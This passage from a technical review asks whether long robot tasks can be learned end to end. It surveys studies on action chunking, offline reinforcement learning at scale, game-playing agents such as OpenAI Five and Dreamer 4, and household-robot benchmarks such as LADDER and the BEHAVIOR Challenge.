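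Two studies from August 2026 suggest that stability is only part of the explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows the policies' success rates in simulation.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
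|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so a shorter chain of decisions cannot explain their success on Libero. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons for that success. An older observation predates the policy's latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. Delays also help the policy reproduce human pauses. People opening a drawer often stop at the handle, and a policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long the robot has waited.

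On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the improvement from chunking. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from many different delays, so it behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel out. Choosing a delay at random at each step recovered most of the rest and matched or beat chunking in three tasks on a real arm. These tests ran at 15 to 20 commands a second, but at 50 to 60, close to π0.5's rate, delays alone could not replace chunks.

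In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) emphasize memory more. They trained policies with two frames of history on a simulated furniture task. When a scripted expert used only information available to the policy, executing one action at a time worked best. When they added hidden pauses and repeated alignments, executing several actions at a time became useful again.

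Compounding error mattered most with little data. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time, but this advantage largely disappeared with 200. Three rounds of HG-DAgger fixed missed insertions. They did not fix endless realignment, because the corrections did not give the policy a memory. With 1,000 demonstrations and 12 to 20 frames of history, policies that executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2%, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

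The studies do not fully agree. Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest this may be due to limited data or the removal of the expert's failed runs. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with long histories usually perform poorly, and attribute this to too little data. If they are right, larger datasets could make memory more useful.

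### When more of the same data is enough

Suppose a policy manages a 200-step task and must keep the same total loss over 400 steps. How much it must improve depends on how errors grow.

| Growth of errors | Required reduction in error per step |
|---|---|
| In proportion to *H*, with recoverable mistakes | 2 times |
| In proportion to *H*² | 4 times |
| By 5% per step | about 17,000 times |

If error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, the amount of data must grow by the same factors. If error falls only with the square root of that number, the last figure becomes about 300 million. Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues, where only success is rewarded, the same number of demonstrations can be enough, although each is twice as long.

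Collecting more of the same data is therefore reasonable when the policy can represent what the expert does and the recordings already show how to recover from mistakes. Ordinary demonstrations may show some recoveries, because operators make mistakes and correct them, but thousands of flawless recordings can still lack these corrections. Adding noise, collecting corrections or letting the robot practise would fill that gap more efficiently than recording more of the same demonstrations. A policy that lacks memory also needs a longer history.

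None of this rules out the strict claim, because that claim lets robots learn from practice as well as imitation. A robot that tries a correction can learn whether it works, which expert recordings may never show. But reinforcement learning also has trouble with long tasks, because errors in its estimates of future reward can accumulate.

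## Scaling reinforcement learning in simulation and games

A simulated robot can produce far more data than a real one, so simulation is a good place to test whether scale can overcome these errors. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard offline RL methods on up to a billion recorded control steps, and they still failed at long tasks. Yet RL systems have won video games that take tens of thousands of decisions. These cases differ mainly in whether the learner could keep practising and in the consequences of each failure.

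### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues chose four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks for offline RL. In one, a robot arm has to put eight cubes in target positions. In two others, the arm solves "Lights Out" puzzles on grids of 4 by 5 and 4 by 6 buttons, where each press also switches the neighbouring buttons. In the last, a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze. The tasks can take more than 1,000 control steps.

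For each task, the team generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. A transition records the situation at one control step, the action taken and the situation that followed. Offline RL researchers typically use about a million. The largest cube and puzzle datasets contained about ten million short behaviours, such as moving one cube. One of the largest real-robot datasets contains at most that many.

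Scripts made the recordings by moving random cubes to random places, pressing random buttons or wandering around the maze, without demonstrating the tasks. The learner had to learn how to combine pieces of these recordings to reach a given goal. It received a reward only for reaching that goal, so putting seven of the eight cubes into place earned no reward.

The team otherwise made the conditions as easy as it could. The policies received exact positions instead of camera images. The team also removed test goals that might be too unlike the data, and checked that the same kind of recordings was enough for versions of the tasks with fewer objects. Poor vision and missing data are therefore unlikely explanations for the failures.

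The team tested four methods. Flow behavior cloning copies the recorded actions that led towards a goal. IQL estimates how good each action is using only recorded actions, and favours those that turned out well. SAC+BC also looks for actions better than the recorded ones, but is penalised for straying too far from them. CRL learns which situations tend to follow an action by comparing real later situations with random ones.

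None of them solved all four tasks, and their success often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports results on the same tasks with a billion transitions. CRL reached 62% in the maze, but no other result was above 20%, and all four methods scored zero with eight cubes. Behavior cloning scored zero on every task, but it was copying random activity, so this is weak evidence about robots that learn from purposeful demonstrations.

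Park and colleagues then made SAC+BC's networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but SAC+BC still could not solve the eight-cube task, and the larger networks sometimes did worse. Changing the architecture, learning rate or batch size did not generally improve results. The largest network took eight days to train, and the team lacked the resources to train a bigger one. It is therefore unknown whether a much larger network would succeed, but the experiment shows that these methods gain little from a great deal of extra data and computation.

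### Why value estimates go wrong

IQL and SAC+BC both use temporal-difference (TD) learning. Suppose a value function estimates how many steps a robot still needs to reach its goal. After each recorded step, TD learning moves the estimate for the old situation towards one step plus the estimate for the new situation. In the more general version, where Q is an estimate of future reward, the target is

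reward + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation)

Here γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less.

The target is partly an estimate, so an error in one situation passes to the situation before it, and eventually back to the start. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error at any point equals the sum of the errors in the single updates from there to the goal. If each update is wrong by 0.1 steps in a 1,000-step task, the estimate at the start will typically be wrong by about 3 steps if the errors are random, and by 100 if they all go in the same direction. Errors often go in the same direction, because choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to select one that is too high.

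In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park argues that TD learning has not scaled the way next-word prediction has, mainly because bias accumulates in TD learning. A language model that learns to predict the next word avoids this bias because its target is a word that someone wrote. Park doubts that current versions of TD learning can scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

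Park and colleagues isolated the problem in a toy task called combination-lock. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with two actions. One moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the first state. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end.

One experiment compared two versions of DQN, a well-known temporal-difference (TD) method. The 1-step version updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state. The 64-step version adds up the rewards from 64 recorded steps before using an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal passes through about 4,096 updates in the 1-step version and about 64 in the 64-step version.

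As the lock got longer, the 1-step version's performance fell faster. The two versions had similar errors in individual updates, but the 1-step version's estimates were much further from the true values and got worse with distance from the goal. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

The test favoured long updates, because the team could supply 64-step recordings without any mistakes in them. Xu and colleagues repeated it with imperfect recordings. With clean data, the 1-step error grew about a thousandfold between locks of 512 and 4,096 states. But when they replaced just 0.2% of the later actions in each recording with wrong ones, 64-step learning broke down, because each update included the cost of any mistakes in its 64 steps. They summarise the trade-off in an approximate formula for the error at the start of a task:

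error² ≈ (*H*/*n*) × *L* + (1 − 1/*n*)² × *H*² × *A*²

Here *H* is the horizon, *n* is the number of recorded steps in each update, *L* is the average squared error of an update, and *A* is the average loss from following a recorded action instead of the policy's own choice. With *H* = 1,000 and *L* = 0.01, 1-step updates give an error of about 3. If *L* stays the same, 10-step updates reduce the error to 1 when the recorded actions are perfect. They raise it to 9 when each recorded action wastes a hundredth of a step on average.

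Errors in value estimates cannot explain every failure, since flow behavior cloning has no value function. Park and colleagues suggest that long tasks also make the policy itself harder to learn. The policy must map every combination of situation and distant goal to the right action, and this mapping gets more complicated as the goal gets further away.

### Dividing the task

To address both problems, Park and colleagues developed SHARSA. One network, trained by imitation on the recordings, takes the current situation and the goal and proposes several subgoals, which are situations the robot might reach a fixed number of steps later. A value function then scores each subgoal by how well the recorded behaviour tended to do after reaching it. Finally, a second network, also trained by imitation, chooses an action that leads towards the highest-scoring subgoal.

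With eight cubes, for example, a good subgoal might have one more cube in place. The second policy then only has to move that cube. The value function also needs fewer updates to carry information back from the goal, because each update covers many control steps.

SHARSA was the only method in the study with more than trivial success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four. Jeon and Lee report that SHARSA succeeded 15% of the time on the eight-cube task. More data did not always improve its results. Long updates without subgoals also helped on several tasks, but no method without subgoals ever solved the eight-cube task in this study.

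SHARSA's success is evidence against relying on scale alone, because changing the learning method worked where using 1,000 times more data had not. But SHARSA chooses its own subgoals, which nobody labelled in advance, so its success does not show that robots need a separate orchestrator.

Cutting a task into pieces can also discard information. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for learners that see only recorded segments of a fixed length, and give three examples:

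- The first action decides whether the episode will succeed, but the steps after it look the same either way. If every segment begins after that action and ends before the result, even unlimited data cannot reveal which action was better.
- A greedy action earns a point at each step but causes a large penalty at the end. A learner that counts only the reward within each segment will choose it every time.
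- Two paths lead to different results, but the learner's description of each situation omits the difference between them. The plate-wiping task in *LongBench* poses the same problem.

These proofs apply more to some methods that use long updates than to others. A 64-step update ends with an estimate of later reward, so a distant penalty can still affect an earlier decision if the situations in between look different. SHARSA's value function can pass information back in the same way. The danger is greatest for methods that cut recordings into windows and ignore everything outside them, and for robots with too little memory.

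### Better ways to learn values

Two methods from late 2026 shorten the chain of estimates further or use long updates more selectively. The method of Jeon and Lee, DCRL, repeatedly cuts a recorded segment in half until it reaches single steps. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first and then combines them. If the value of reaching a goal shrinks by a factor of γ with each step, then along a recorded route

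V(start, goal) = V(start, midpoint) × V(midpoint, goal)

A segment of 1,024 steps therefore needs ten rounds of combination instead of up to 1,024 single-step updates. Another part of the training joins pieces from different recordings, because a recorded route is often not the shortest one. When Jeon and Lee trained the long segments before the short ones, success in the maze fell from 93% to 18%.

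The table shows success rates after training on a billion transitions.

| Method | Maze | 4 × 5 puzzle | 4 × 6 puzzle | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four standard methods | 62% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| TD learning with long updates | 78% | 92% | 53% | 0% |
| SHARSA | 42% | 90% | 55% | 15% |
| DCRL | 93% | 100% | 87% | 5% |

DCRL doesn't use a separate policy to choose subgoals, so a single policy can go much further than the first study suggested. But SHARSA still does better with eight cubes, even though the maze takes more steps. Jeon and Lee conclude that length cannot be the only difficulty. Eight cubes can also be arranged in a vast number of ways, which the number of control steps doesn't measure.

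DCRL assumes that an action always has the same result, which is not true of a robot whose grip sometimes slips. It also did much worse in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark where a robot arm must complete four subtasks in a row. After training on 1,239 recordings, it completed all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the next-best method.

HQL, a method from Xu and colleagues, is designed to keep the benefit of long updates without including recorded mistakes. It extends an update past a recorded action only if it estimates that the action is at least as good as several alternatives. In the test that measured update lengths, 77% of updates covered only a single step and none covered more than six.

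After training on recordings and then practising online, HQL averaged 74% on six groups of OGBench tasks that last 500 to 4,000 steps. The best ordinary TD method averaged 49%. A version of HQL with action chunking reached 81%. This version also averaged 82% on eight robot-arm tasks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps from OCBench, a benchmark introduced in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). The best rival averaged 53%. The OCBench comparison used only one training run per method, and neither test included the eight-cube task.

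### Nearly unlimited practice

OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, had far more practice than any of these simulated robots. In the game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chose an action about 20,000 times per match.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game by playing against itself. It faced its latest version in 80% of its games and older versions in the rest. At the peak of training, a single update used almost 3 million time steps, or about four and a half days of continuous play. Training ran for 180 days spread over ten months. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against public teams, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

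OpenAI Five is good evidence for the strict claim. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes, with no separate system to choose their subgoals. But the system also had a lot of help. The reward included extra signals for things like collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found these important for successful training. Hand-written rules handled purchases, and the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

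OpenAI Five used PPO, an on-policy method. According to *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, these methods accumulate less bias because they can estimate rewards from longer stretches of fresh experience. But their estimates are noisier, so they need a lot of experience.

Practice alone was not enough in Minecraft, another game that researchers use to study long tasks. The player explores a world made of blocks, collects materials and uses them to make better tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave their agent the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a human player, and it acted 20 times a second. Getting even one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that acts at random almost never succeeds and has nothing to learn from.

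Their solution was to begin with imitation. They recorded people's key presses and mouse movements during 1,962 hours of play and trained a model to infer these actions from video. They used this model to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, then trained a policy to copy them. In an hour of play, which is 72,000 actions, the policy made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the people they had hired to play. With further imitation training on more specific videos, it got as far as making stone tools.

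Baker and colleagues then trained the policy with RL in ten-minute episodes of 12,000 actions, and it learned to make diamond tools. A skilled person needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make them. RL took the policy much further than imitation had, but it built on skills from imitation that it could hardly have discovered from scratch.

### Practice inside a learned model

In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park suggests that an agent could practise in a world model instead of the real environment. He reasons that learning to predict the world is supervised learning, which scales well, and that on-policy RL could then train the agent inside the model.

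*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents an agent called Dreamer 4. An earlier version, DreamerV3, had learned from scratch to collect diamonds in Minecraft, but it had to practise in the real game. Dreamer 4 instead learned from only 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the next video frames from the player's actions, then to copy those actions and predict when the player would receive a reward. Finally, it improved its policy through RL inside its own predictions of the game.

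The team tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. A VLA trained by imitation on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagined practice helped more with the later items than the early ones, which is encouraging for long tasks.

However, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of prompts that specified which item to pursue next on the way to a diamond. Its discount factor also gave a reward 17 seconds away only about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The list therefore handled most of the long-range planning, in a task that takes an experienced person 20 minutes. The world model's context covered only 9.6 seconds, much less than a robot needs to remember what it put in a drawer.

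An agent can also learn to exploit its world model's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early example from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom. The agent discovered how to extinguish fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

In Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft tests, a penalty kept the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings, which should limit this problem. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) studied the problem directly in a simpler game in the same genre as Dota 2, using imagined episodes of 1,400 steps instead of the usual 15 to 20.

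At first, a policy trained this way won no real games. Longer episodes and better rewards raised its win rate to 33.7% from one side of the map, but its results in real games collapsed with further training. No measurement inside the imagined games reliably predicted this collapse. In the situations the policy had learned to reach, the model predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there really were.

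Kieto fixed this by retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games and keeping the policy close to the best version so far. The policy then won 70.2% of 600 real games from that side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the opponent also won none from there when it played against itself. The process took about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy. The policy's training signal came from imagined games instead of real ones, but it still had to be checked often in real games.

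### Finishing Minecraft by writing programs

By October 2026, agents had gone much further in Minecraft without game-specific training. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of an agent based on Google's language model in a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents did so after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

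The agents played by writing short programs, such as one to walk to a place and mine the iron nearby, and reading text reports of what happened. They did not press keys or look at the screen. Existing software handled basic actions and found routes around obstacles. A player taking 20 actions a second would take almost 2 million actions in 27 hours. The four agents together ran 2,783 programs, or about 700 each, so each agent made far fewer decisions in sequence than the length of the run suggests.

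They also failed often. The players died 605 times, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. But a dead player could return to its base, and teammates sometimes recovered the items it had dropped. The agents also wrote down what they learned. About 21 hours into the run, one found that crystals on nearby pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next few hours, then killed the dragon.

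This was a single run on Easy difficulty, and the agents' training data already included a lot about Minecraft. The agents also received the exact positions of nearby blocks and creatures, including those hidden behind solid rock. The result shows that a learned model can work toward a goal for more than a day and recover from hundreds of failures. It supports only the planning part of the loose claim, because ordinary software supplied the movement skills that a robot would have to learn.

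### What the games had that a robot lacks

| System | Length of one episode | How it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | About 20,000 decisions | Real games against itself | Won 99.4% of public games |
| VPT | 12,000 actions in the RL stage | Imitation of web video, then real play | Made diamond tools |
| Dreamer 4 | 72,000 actions | Recorded play, then imagined play | Found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |
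| Kieto's agent | Up to 6,000 steps | Imagined play, with real games to correct the model | Won 70.2% from one side, none from the other |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | 27 hours | No training for the task; notes from its own attempts | Won its only run |

These successes do not contradict the results of Park and colleagues, because the systems learned under very different conditions. One important difference is online practice, which lets a system try an action it has overestimated and correct the estimate from the result. An offline learner cannot do this. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, HQL averaged 40% after learning from recordings and 74% after online practice. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, it went from 1% to 87%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training. Practice also does not make up for an unsuitable method, since a rival that relied on action chunking scored zero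 in both humanoid mazes before and after practice.

The rewards also differed. Park and colleagues rewarded only the finished task, while OpenAI Five and Kieto's agent earned rewards for progress along the way, and Dreamer 4 had a separate reward for each item. Access to exact information about the world cannot explain the conflicting results, because both OpenAI Five and the simulated robots that failed with eight cubes had it.

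People can give a real robot some of these advantages. They can divide a chore into subgoals and reward progress on each, although judging whether a plate is clean is harder than checking whether a player owns an iron pickaxe. Large amounts of practice are much harder to provide. A single robot working nonstop would need four and a half days to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five used in one of its largest updates. Some companies let robots practise on real jobs, but with far fewer trials.

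Resetting a task is also harder with a robot than in a game. A game can restart in seconds with every object back in place, and a player who dies 605 times does no lasting damage. In a kitchen, someone has to clean up after a failed attempt and replace whatever the robot broke.

A learned world model could supply plentiful trials and automatic resets if it predicted contact between objects accurately enough. Hafner and colleagues also trained their world model on robot recordings, and people could use it to make a simulated robot pick up objects and flip over a bowl, but the researchers did not train a robot policy in it. Kieto's results suggest that such a policy would still need regular trials on a real robot to reveal the model's errors.

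## Robot tests that vary the length of the task

To measure the effect of length alone, researchers need tasks that get longer while the scene, objects and skills stay much the same. CALVIN and LIBERO-Long, two common simulated tests of long tasks, do not meet this requirement.

In CALVIN's usual test, a robot arm follows five instructions in a row, but the test program gives the policy one instruction at a time. A good score shows that the policy can start each short task from wherever the last one left the arm and the objects. The policy never has to break up a long instruction or work out what comes next, so *LADDER* counts every CALVIN task as a single subgoal.

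LIBERO-Long gives the policy the whole instruction, but its ten tasks average only 1.6 object placements. Researchers usually train policies on demonstrations of the same tasks, so a policy can learn each short sequence as a whole. The tasks also have no shorter or longer versions, so the benchmark cannot measure how success changes with length. Action chunking alone made a very large difference on these tasks, which Lazzati and colleagues call Libero-10, so a high score may reflect steadier control more than an ability to carry out long instructions.

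Han, Qiu and colleagues note in *RoboCerebra* that earlier tests of multi-step tasks typically have two to five subtasks and fewer than 500 control steps. Their own simulated household tasks average 2,972 steps.

### Adding objects to the same scene

The LADDER team designed its 145 tasks to get longer one object at a time. A short task might be "put the carrot on the plate". The next adds a spoon, and the longest require ten placements. Of the 145 tasks, 138 have a shorter or longer version in the same scene. The time limit grows with the number of subgoals, and the team used scripted policies to confirm that the robot could complete every layout.

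The team tested two robot arms in three sets of simulated scenes. The small WidowX arm ran a VLA with 2.8 billion weights, trained on about 44,000 demonstrations. The Franka arm ran a version of π0.5 further trained on about 76,000 demonstrations. Most of these demonstrations show short tasks, and neither policy was trained on the test tasks. Each system made 2,024 attempts in total.

The table combines the results from all three sets of scenes. The "independent steps" column shows what the end-to-end policies would achieve if every placement succeeded 85.4% of the time, whatever had happened before.

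| Subgoals | End-to-end policy | Independent steps | With planner and checks | With perfect subgoals | GPT-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 85% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73% | 58.4% | 64.7% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 62% | 36.0% | 42.9% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 53% | 19.9% | 26.2% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 45% | 8.3% | 11.1% | 51.9% |

The end-to-end policies did far worse than the formula *p*^*n* predicts. Some arms and scenes were easier than others, but calculating the prediction separately for each set of scenes widens the gap. Accumulated slips are also unlikely to explain such a large drop in success with two objects, because the robot has made only one placement before the second.

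The "perfect subgoals" column suggests another cause. In these runs, the simulator gave the same policies one subgoal at a time, checked the result exactly and let them retry. They placed a single object 80.2% of the time. Squaring that gives 64%, almost exactly their success rate with two objects. The policies could therefore usually place a second object if they got a new, simple instruction for it, but they failed much more often when one sentence named both objects.

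The end-to-end policies succeeded in 0.6% of attempts at instructions such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate". With a planner naming one object at a time, they succeeded in about 39%. The Franka arm succeeded in only 2.2% of attempts at tasks in which two to ten objects had to go to different places, and it often chose the wrong container. But when two, six or ten objects all had to go into the same bin, in any order, it succeeded in 14 of 24 attempts.

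This also means that the fall in the table is partly due to factors other than length. One-object tasks have a single destination by definition, while longer tasks include more complicated kinds, such as moving an object to a towel and back. The Franka's only five-object task with a single container also required a set order. That helps explain why the Franka scored zero with five objects but 10.4% with six, where one task let it fill the bin in any order. Longer tasks also put more objects on the table, so the arm has more to knock over.

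Success with one object is a poor predictor of success with several. On the Franka scenes, the LADDER team also tested Cosmos-3, a policy built from a model that predicts video. Cosmos-3 and π0.5 both succeeded in all 16 attempts with one object. With two objects, π0.5 succeeded 46.9% of the time and Cosmos-3 12.5%.

### What planning and checking add

The end-to-end policies succeeded in 11.0% of attempts across all task lengths. LADDER then added a planner in three stages. First, a vision-language model split the instruction into subgoals, and a timer decided when to move to the next one. This raised success to about 18%. Replacing the timer with a rule that moved on when the gripper opened after holding something raised it to 21.7%. Finally, the vision-language model checked each result from the camera image and had the policy retry if necessary, which raised success to 25.0%.

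Simpler instructions alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. Checking whether each subgoal was complete also mattered, because systems without this check lost 33% to 43% of all subgoals by moving on too early, compared with 3.4% for the system that checked. When the model classified a subgoal as complete, it was correct 88.6% of the time, but it detected only 61.8% of completed subgoals. As a result, the robot wasted time repeating work it had already done.

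Better planning and checking could not have helped these policies much more, since even perfect subgoals brought them to only 29.6%. More time would not have helped much either, since the system with checks completed 42.1% of all subgoals in the first half of the time allowed and 49.5% by the end. It often kept failing at an early subgoal and never reached the later ones. With five objects, perfect subgoals gave a success rate of 11.1%, well below the 33% expected if the steps were independent. The later placements were probably harder, although the different mix of tasks may also explain some of the gap.

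Systems that did not use a learned robot policy did much better. GPT-Policy, in which the language model GPT-6 Astra chooses one ready-made movement at a time, succeeded in 62.0% of attempts. Its success rate also fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. If each step succeeded independently at its one-object rate of 89.6%, GPT-Policy would complete 58% of five-object tasks and 33% of ten-object tasks. It actually completed 52% and 39%.

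This suggests that the end-to-end policies' collapse was not an unavoidable result of longer tasks. However, the simulator gave GPT-Policy an important advantage by providing exact distances to every visible surface. GPT-Policy also cost about $4 per attempt, compared with less than five cents for the system that combined a planner and checks with a learned policy.

GPT-6 Astra's abilities cannot explain the whole difference. PSP-Agent, the LADDER team's own system, also used ready-made movements and exact distances, but it used the same cheaper vision-language model as the planner with checks. It still succeeded in 40.1% of attempts, more than the learned policies did with perfect subgoals. Adding a planner did not guarantee success, since TiPToP, the planning system Kumar helped build, found no plan for about half of its subgoals and completed only 9.4% of tasks.

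LADDER also tested ten vision-language models on planning and perception without a robot. The best two turned 93.1% of instructions into the correct list of placements. The planning test was fairly easy because most instructions already named every object and its destination. The models had more trouble judging from an image which subgoals were complete. The best model got every answer right for only 70.8% of images. Images from longer tasks required more answers, and a single mistake counted as a failure.

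### The same comparison on real arms

The LADDER team repeated some of the tests on real robots, with 12 attempts at each task. On the WidowX arm, the end-to-end policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts with one object but only one of 84 attempts with two or three. If its chance of success with each object had stayed at 66.7%, independent of the others, it would have succeeded in about 44% of attempts with two objects and 30% with three.

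| Multi-object tasks | End-to-end policy | With planner and checks | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, 2 to 3 objects | 1.2% | 31.0% | 76.2% |
| Franka, 2 to 5 objects | 5.6% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

The ranking on the real Franka was the same as in simulation. The end-to-end policy failed all 12 attempts at a two-object task that required leaving another object alone, but it succeeded in 10 of 12 when it received one subgoal at a time. Because the physical work was the same, this is strong evidence that the instruction itself was a problem.

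PSP-Agent also did well on the real arms, where it had to estimate distances from camera images. But this comparison was less fair than the one in simulation, because PSP-Agent ran a month after the other two systems and had about twice as many steps on the five-object Franka task. The 75.0% also leaves out an earlier run of that task, in which PSP-Agent failed all 12 attempts. Counting that run instead of the later one would lower the figure to about 67%. The team did not test GPT-Policy on the real arms.

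The simulated and real tests covered only picking up objects and putting them down on a tabletop. More importantly for the strict claim, the policies had learned mostly from short tasks. The tests show that such policies do not automatically combine their skills when given a longer instruction. They do not show what would happen if the training data were larger or included many demonstrations of multi-object tasks. A policy might need only a modest number of these demonstrations to learn that "the carrot and the spoon" means two placements. The failures that remained even with perfect subgoals would be harder to fix.

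### Training on whole household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which a simulated robot does household chores, provides long demonstrations. The robot has a wheeled base and two arms, and must move between rooms as well as handle objects. For the 2025 competition, the organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks, totalling more than 1,200 hours.

The tasks last 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest average 14 minutes, according to the winning team's report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). At 30 control steps per second, those times equal about 12,000 and 25,000 steps. The tasks range from simple ones, such as turning on a radio, to cooking a meal.

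The competition ranks entries by Q-score, which gives partial credit for the parts of a task's goal that the robot achieves. The winning entry, from the team Robot Learning Collective, scored 0.26 on layouts the team had not seen. It fully completed 12.4% of tasks, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). The second-placed team completed 11.4%. By comparison, the VLA MolmoAct2 averages up to 95.9% on LIBERO, as Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*.

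The winners started from π0.5 and trained it on the competition's demonstrations. They replaced written instructions with a learned code for each task. They also trained the network to recognise which stage of the task it had reached, because the same view can require different actions at different times. A hand-written rule reopened the gripper after a missed grasp, but most of the behaviour was learned. The team needed four versions of the policy to cover the 50 tasks.

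Unlike LADDER, this test did not require the robot to combine skills in new ways. The robot had 200 demonstrations of every task and was tested on the same tasks in different layouts. The best policies still usually failed, so a few hundred complete demonstrations of each task were not enough for reliable performance with 2025 methods.

### A large improvement in one year

The 2026 edition doubled the number of tasks to 100 and added four houses. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) reports a total of 20,000 demonstrations lasting 1,950 hours. The time limit for robots fell from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration.

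Scores still rose sharply from 2025 to 2026. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the winning team, The North Star, finished 48.2% of tasks with a Q-score of 0.683. Their own team came second with 41.2%. A team also called The North Star had come fourth in 2025 with 7.6%. The top entries faced hidden layouts, and the organisers banned teams from submitting the best of several runs.

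More training data and larger models may account for some of this improvement, but teams also built a lot of structure into their systems. He et al. started with a 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3, a model that predicts future video as well as actions. They trained it on all 20,000 demonstrations, then added smaller sets of specialised weights, some for certain groups of tasks and others for picking, placing, opening and closing. Another network estimates the robot's progress and helps decide which set to use.

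| Version of He and colleagues' system | Full success on public layouts |
|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 21.3% |
| With weights for groups of tasks | 26.9% |
| With weights for skills and the best settings for each task | 38.1% |
| Complete system | 40.9% |

The one-policy version is the closest of these to the strict claim, though it still gets information about its progress from a separate network. It succeeds about half as often as the complete system. Specialisation also helped another team. In its report, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a single shared policy scored 0.452 on 50 of the tasks, and task-specific versions scored 0.576.

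That team then added a system that diagnoses failures and corrects the policy's movements. This raised full success across all 100 tasks from 40.6% to 45.4% on the public layouts. The team's official result on hidden layouts was 32.0%, so the public result probably overstates how well the system works in new layouts.

He and colleagues' repeated attempts suggest that the robot could often do a task but not reliably. Across all their evaluations, at least one attempt succeeded on 79.5% of the public layouts. The attempts used different versions of the system, so no single version had this success rate. The gap between 79.5% and 40.9% means many failures occurred on layouts that some version had completed in another attempt.

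### Evidence from a single policy

Larchenko and colleagues, the 2025 winners, provide a more direct comparison because they kept much of their original design. They thought they had trained their first policy too briefly. In 2026 they trained one policy on all 100 tasks, for about one full pass through the demonstrations. On the previous year's 50 tasks, their Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the robot had less time.

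The gain is encouraging for people who expect scale to help with long tasks. But Larchenko and colleagues say they cannot attribute it to longer training alone, because they also improved the model, fixed mistakes in the data and added demonstrations of 50 new tasks. The number of demonstrations per task stayed at 200.

In the 2025 data, some demonstrators kept moving after finishing the task, and the policy learned to stop working too early. Larchenko and colleagues cut these endings out in 2026. On ten tasks they reviewed in both years, failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half. Failures of dexterity, such as missed grasps, stayed about as common, perhaps partly because more attempts lasted long enough to reach the difficult movements.

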